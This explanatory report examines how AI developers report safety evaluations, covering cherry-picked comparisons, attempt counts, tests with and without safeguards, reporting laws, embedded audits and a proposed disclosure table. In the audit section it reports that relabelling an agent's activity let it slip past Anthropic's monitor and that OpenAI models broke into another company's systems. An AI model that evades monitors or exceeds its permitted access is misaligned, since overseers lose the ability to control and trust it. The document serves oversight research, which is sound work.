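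The same card shows how readers can check a developer's results when it publishes all its scores, including the bad ones. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and describes most of the differences as not statistically significant. Across 15 general safety comparisons (eight on text, four on images and three on long simulated conversations), Sol scored lower in 13. If the two models were equally safe and the results independent, Sol would score lower in at least 13 only about 0.4% of the time.

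However, OpenAI also ran six tests of how the models treat teenagers, and Sol scored higher in five. Over all 21 comparisons, the chance of a result this bad for Sol rises to about 9%. The categories overlap, so neither figure is exact, but a reader who saw only one set of tests could reach a different conclusion from one who saw both.

OpenAI reported three significant declines for Sol, on gore, sexual content and self-harm. The self-harm decline was in long simulated conversations, where the share of responses that broke its policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI says it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in online experiments, but it gives no figures. It says it will investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

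The choice of earlier model also affects how good a result looks. Sol scored 0.765 on gore, which is worse than the June model's 0.827 but much better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.604. OpenAI used the more demanding comparison for gore, but its table on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, includes the May version and not the June model.

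Disclosing several results can also stop readers from trusting one of them too much. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If, hypothetically, a monitor caught 80% of Sol's bad behaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if the two models behaved equally badly. Astra may well behave better, but readers can't tell from the number of flags alone.

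### Counting attempts across reports

Developers differ in how they report repeated attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic reported success within five tries for some long virology tasks, while OpenAI often reported success on a single try for tests of AI self-improvement. It found no mention of repeated attempts in the reports by Google DeepMind and Meta. Readers of those reports therefore couldn't tell whether a low score meant the model had failed once or many times.

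Developers also change the number of attempts from one card to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten trials on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI reduced the number of answers in its majority votes on a mathematics test from 64 to eight.

The second change matters more. Averaging over more trials only makes a score steadier, but taking a majority vote over more answers usually raises it, because correct answers outvote occasional mistakes. A reader who compared an old score based on a vote over 64 answers with a new one based on eight could therefore miss a real improvement.

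Developers also choose the cutoff for counting a result as positive. cheema explains that the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2's awareness of tests is the share of transcripts that a judge model scored at six or higher on a ten-point scale, and complains that the wording is confusing and the disclosure incomplete. If the developer reported the share at every cutoff, readers could see whether the rise from earlier models depends on choosing six.

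*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that companies underestimate their models' capabilities because they don't try hard enough to elicit them, and that they publish too little for outsiders to tell how serious the problem is. Publishing the number of attempts would help outsiders judge the problem but wouldn't fix it, because a developer can make many weak attempts.

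### A checklist for reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. Several of them would help readers judge a selected result:

- which versions of the model the developer tested, and whether any was identical to the one it released
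- which prompts, tools and sampling methods it used
- the average or highest score, with a margin of error and the number of runs
- the results under other major test conditions, or a statement that the developer tried none
- the results that would have changed its conclusion, and whether it decided on them in advance

McCaslin and colleagues argue that routinely reporting other test conditions may discourage cherry-picking. But the standard doesn't explicitly cover the number of setups a developer tried and dropped. A developer that tried 40 prompts and kept one could partly meet the elicitation criterion by describing the one it kept. To meet the criterion fully, the developer would also have to describe how it designed that prompt.

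*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. The review leaves out expert red-teaming and studies of human participants, which the standard doesn't cover.

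Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which include example questions, full details of elicitation and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. For its best-reported test, the Gemini report met five of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and eight of 22 on another.

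Each company left out something that another included. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test, which the other two companies did not, but its report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models and left out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores for six tests, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the other three.

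A missing detail about the same virology test could have misled readers of the o3 report. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point gain in a dangerous capability that the easier version had not shown. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report.

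The comparison covers only three spring 2025 reports from companies that were already among the most open. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model with or without its safeguards, and the two results support different claims. Tests without safeguards estimate what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its refusals, rather than with ordinary access, which tests with safeguards estimate.

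Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report safety tests of their models both with and without safeguards. In early 2025 they found that OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had focused on testing versions that seldom refused, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba had given no details of either kind of test.

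In a small experiment, Bowen and colleagues estimated four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry from about 400 multiple-choice questions, which the models rarely refused. They then asked each model 39 open-ended versions of the questions to see how often it would comply. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%, a difference that the knowledge scores alone would not have shown.

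The compliance rates are imprecise because the test used only 39 requests. A model that complied with five could have a true rate from about 4% to 27%. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is too large to be due to chance, but the test can't rank the three models that complied least.

The version of a model without safeguards doesn't always appear the most dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. Training the model not to refuse may have made it slightly less capable. A developer that tests both versions but publishes results for only one may therefore understate the danger, whichever it chooses.

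Readers also need to know which version of a model a bad result describes. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, and the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. That is a concern about the model itself, and the same test with the safeguards on would show how much protection they add.

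### What the law requires

Four sets of rules cover how the largest developers must report their safety tests:

| Rules | Main duties that bear on test results | Do they require a public count of variants? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's most serious risks | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No |
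| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year | No |

The EU Code is the most demanding on this point. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must explain to the AI Office how they ran and scored their evaluations, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across versions and test settings. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling prevents developers from picking their best examples.

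A complete set of results would let the AI Office count the variants itself. But the developer decides which results are relevant, and it could argue that the scores of discarded checkpoints are irrelevant. The public sees at most a summary. Bowen and colleagues praised an earlier draft for requiring a comparison of the model's risk with and without safeguards, and the final Code kept a similar requirement.

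California's law requires only summaries, so a developer could describe the test that the released model passed without mentioning earlier failures. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a regulator could argue that some omissions are misleading. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. These redaction requirements don't cover results that were never included in the document.

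Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer to hire a third party for an annual "independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The auditor won't necessarily look for hidden variants. But if the developer promised in its own framework to log every variant and every release attempt, the auditor could check whether it had done so. The EU Code also requires outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but they test the model rather than audit the developer's records.

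### What an auditor would need to see

Most outside evaluators test a model through an external connection, so they see only the variants they receive. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own staff. Their list of material to inspect includes the developer's evaluation records across training checkpoints. An evaluator with those records could notice a harmful tendency that rose during training and then fell sharply, which a test of the final model might miss.

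There have been two such assessments so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Neither assessment audited which variants the developer had tested. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more embedded evaluators.

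METR found that monitoring at Anthropic covered only activity labelled as coming from a particular product, so changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity and let it avoid the monitor. A test log given to auditors has the same weakness if it includes only the runs that staff label as official tests.

An auditor can look for unlogged tests by comparing the log with the developer's records of computing jobs. If 5% of test runs are missing from the log, checking 59 runs at random will find at least one missing run about 95% of the time. But if the developer hid only five of 1,000 runs, the same check would miss all five about 74% of the time. Matching every run automatically and then asking staff about any gaps is therefore better. Charnock and colleagues also recommend interviews because staff may know about practices that nobody wrote down.

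Evaluators also need control over what they publish, which METR did not fully have in its reviews of Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and never a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected the report's conclusions. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluator its reasons.

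### A one-page disclosure table

A developer could fit most of what readers need into seven rows for each important claim. This table describes an invented model:

| | The released model is safe enough | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | It gives harmful responses to fewer than 1% of requests like those in the test | It solves fewer than half of a set of hacking tasks within 30 tries each, using the best setup we found |
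| **Family** | Every checkpoint and system prompt that we could have released | Every checkpoint and setup that we tried on these tasks |
| **Number tested** | 12 checkpoints × 2 system prompts = 24 variants | 3 checkpoints × 10 setups = 30 variants |
| **Selection rule** | Most helpful variant with a harm rate below 0.5% on development prompts | Highest score on 60 search tasks (38%) |
| **Correction** | This was our second release attempt, so we used a 0.76% level instead of 3.04%, which allows two harmful responses in 1,000 | None, because we ran only the winning variant on fresh tasks |
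| **Fresh-data result** | 2 harmful responses to 1,000 new requests | 47 of 150 new tasks solved (31%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 39%) |
| **Omitted results** | Our first candidate failed, with 9 harmful responses to 1,000 requests. The auditor has the scores of the other 22 variants | Two setups broke partway through. The auditor has their partial results and all the prompts |

The levels in the first column come from the error budget for an unknown number of tests. The developer could have allowed up to four harmful responses in 1,000 on a first attempt, but can allow only two on the second. A second candidate with three or four would have failed, but would have appeared to pass if the developer had left out the first attempt.

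The final test needs no correction for the 24 variants because it used new requests. The number of variants tried is still worth publishing, along with the number that failed the first screen, because many failures would cast doubt on the training method.

For the dangerous ability, the fall from 38% to 31% is about what one would expect after picking the highest of 30 scores. The table shows how hard the developer tried, but a reader who thinks a skilled attacker could do much better than the developer's ten setups can still reject the claim.

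The developer should start filling in the table when it writes its plan, before testing, and add the results afterwards. It should give each claim its own column, because a single total for the whole release would mix tests that support different decisions.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A prompt that gets dangerous biological advice from a model would help an attacker, and a working elicitation method may be commercially valuable. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold such details if it gives them to an independent third party, who confirms this in the published report. But the number of prompts a developer tried is much less sensitive than the prompts themselves, so security is a weak reason to leave it out.

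Competitors could learn a little about how a company trains its models from the number of checkpoints it discloses. If that is a serious concern, the developer could publish a range, such as "20 to 30 variants", and readers could correct for the higher number. It could also rely on a result from fresh data, as long as it disclosed any earlier failed attempts.

Disclosure should take little work if the testing software records each run automatically. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. Audits take more staff time, because employees have to answer auditors' questions, prepare documents and supervise their access. Charnock and colleagues suggest reusable contracts and a dedicated contact at each company to reduce this work. They also note that outsiders can test checkpoints while training continues, so outside testing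 need not delay a release.

Legal risk is harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues warn that a court may be able to compel disclosure of documents that a company has shared with an evaluator. A developer that fears this may record less, which would make hidden variants harder to find. Rules that require developers to keep a log would reduce the temptation to record less, because a missing log would be a violation.

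Disclosure could also discourage testing. If journalists treat 30 attempts to elicit a dangerous ability as a sign that something is wrong, a developer may decide to make only three. The disclosure table partly reduces this risk by listing such attempts in a separate column, where a higher number makes a claim of safety more convincing.

Giving the full log only to an auditor would address most of the objections about secrecy and security. Bowen and colleagues suggest a version of this in which government AI safety institutes receive the full methods and results and write public summaries. But the public then has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for access or income, and readers learn very little from a statement that the auditor "reviewed the evaluations".

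A better compromise is for the developer to publish the table and for the auditor to state publicly whether the table's counts match the full log. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the log on the day of release, a short code that would change if anyone altered the log. An auditor could then check a year later that nobody had removed a failed test since release.
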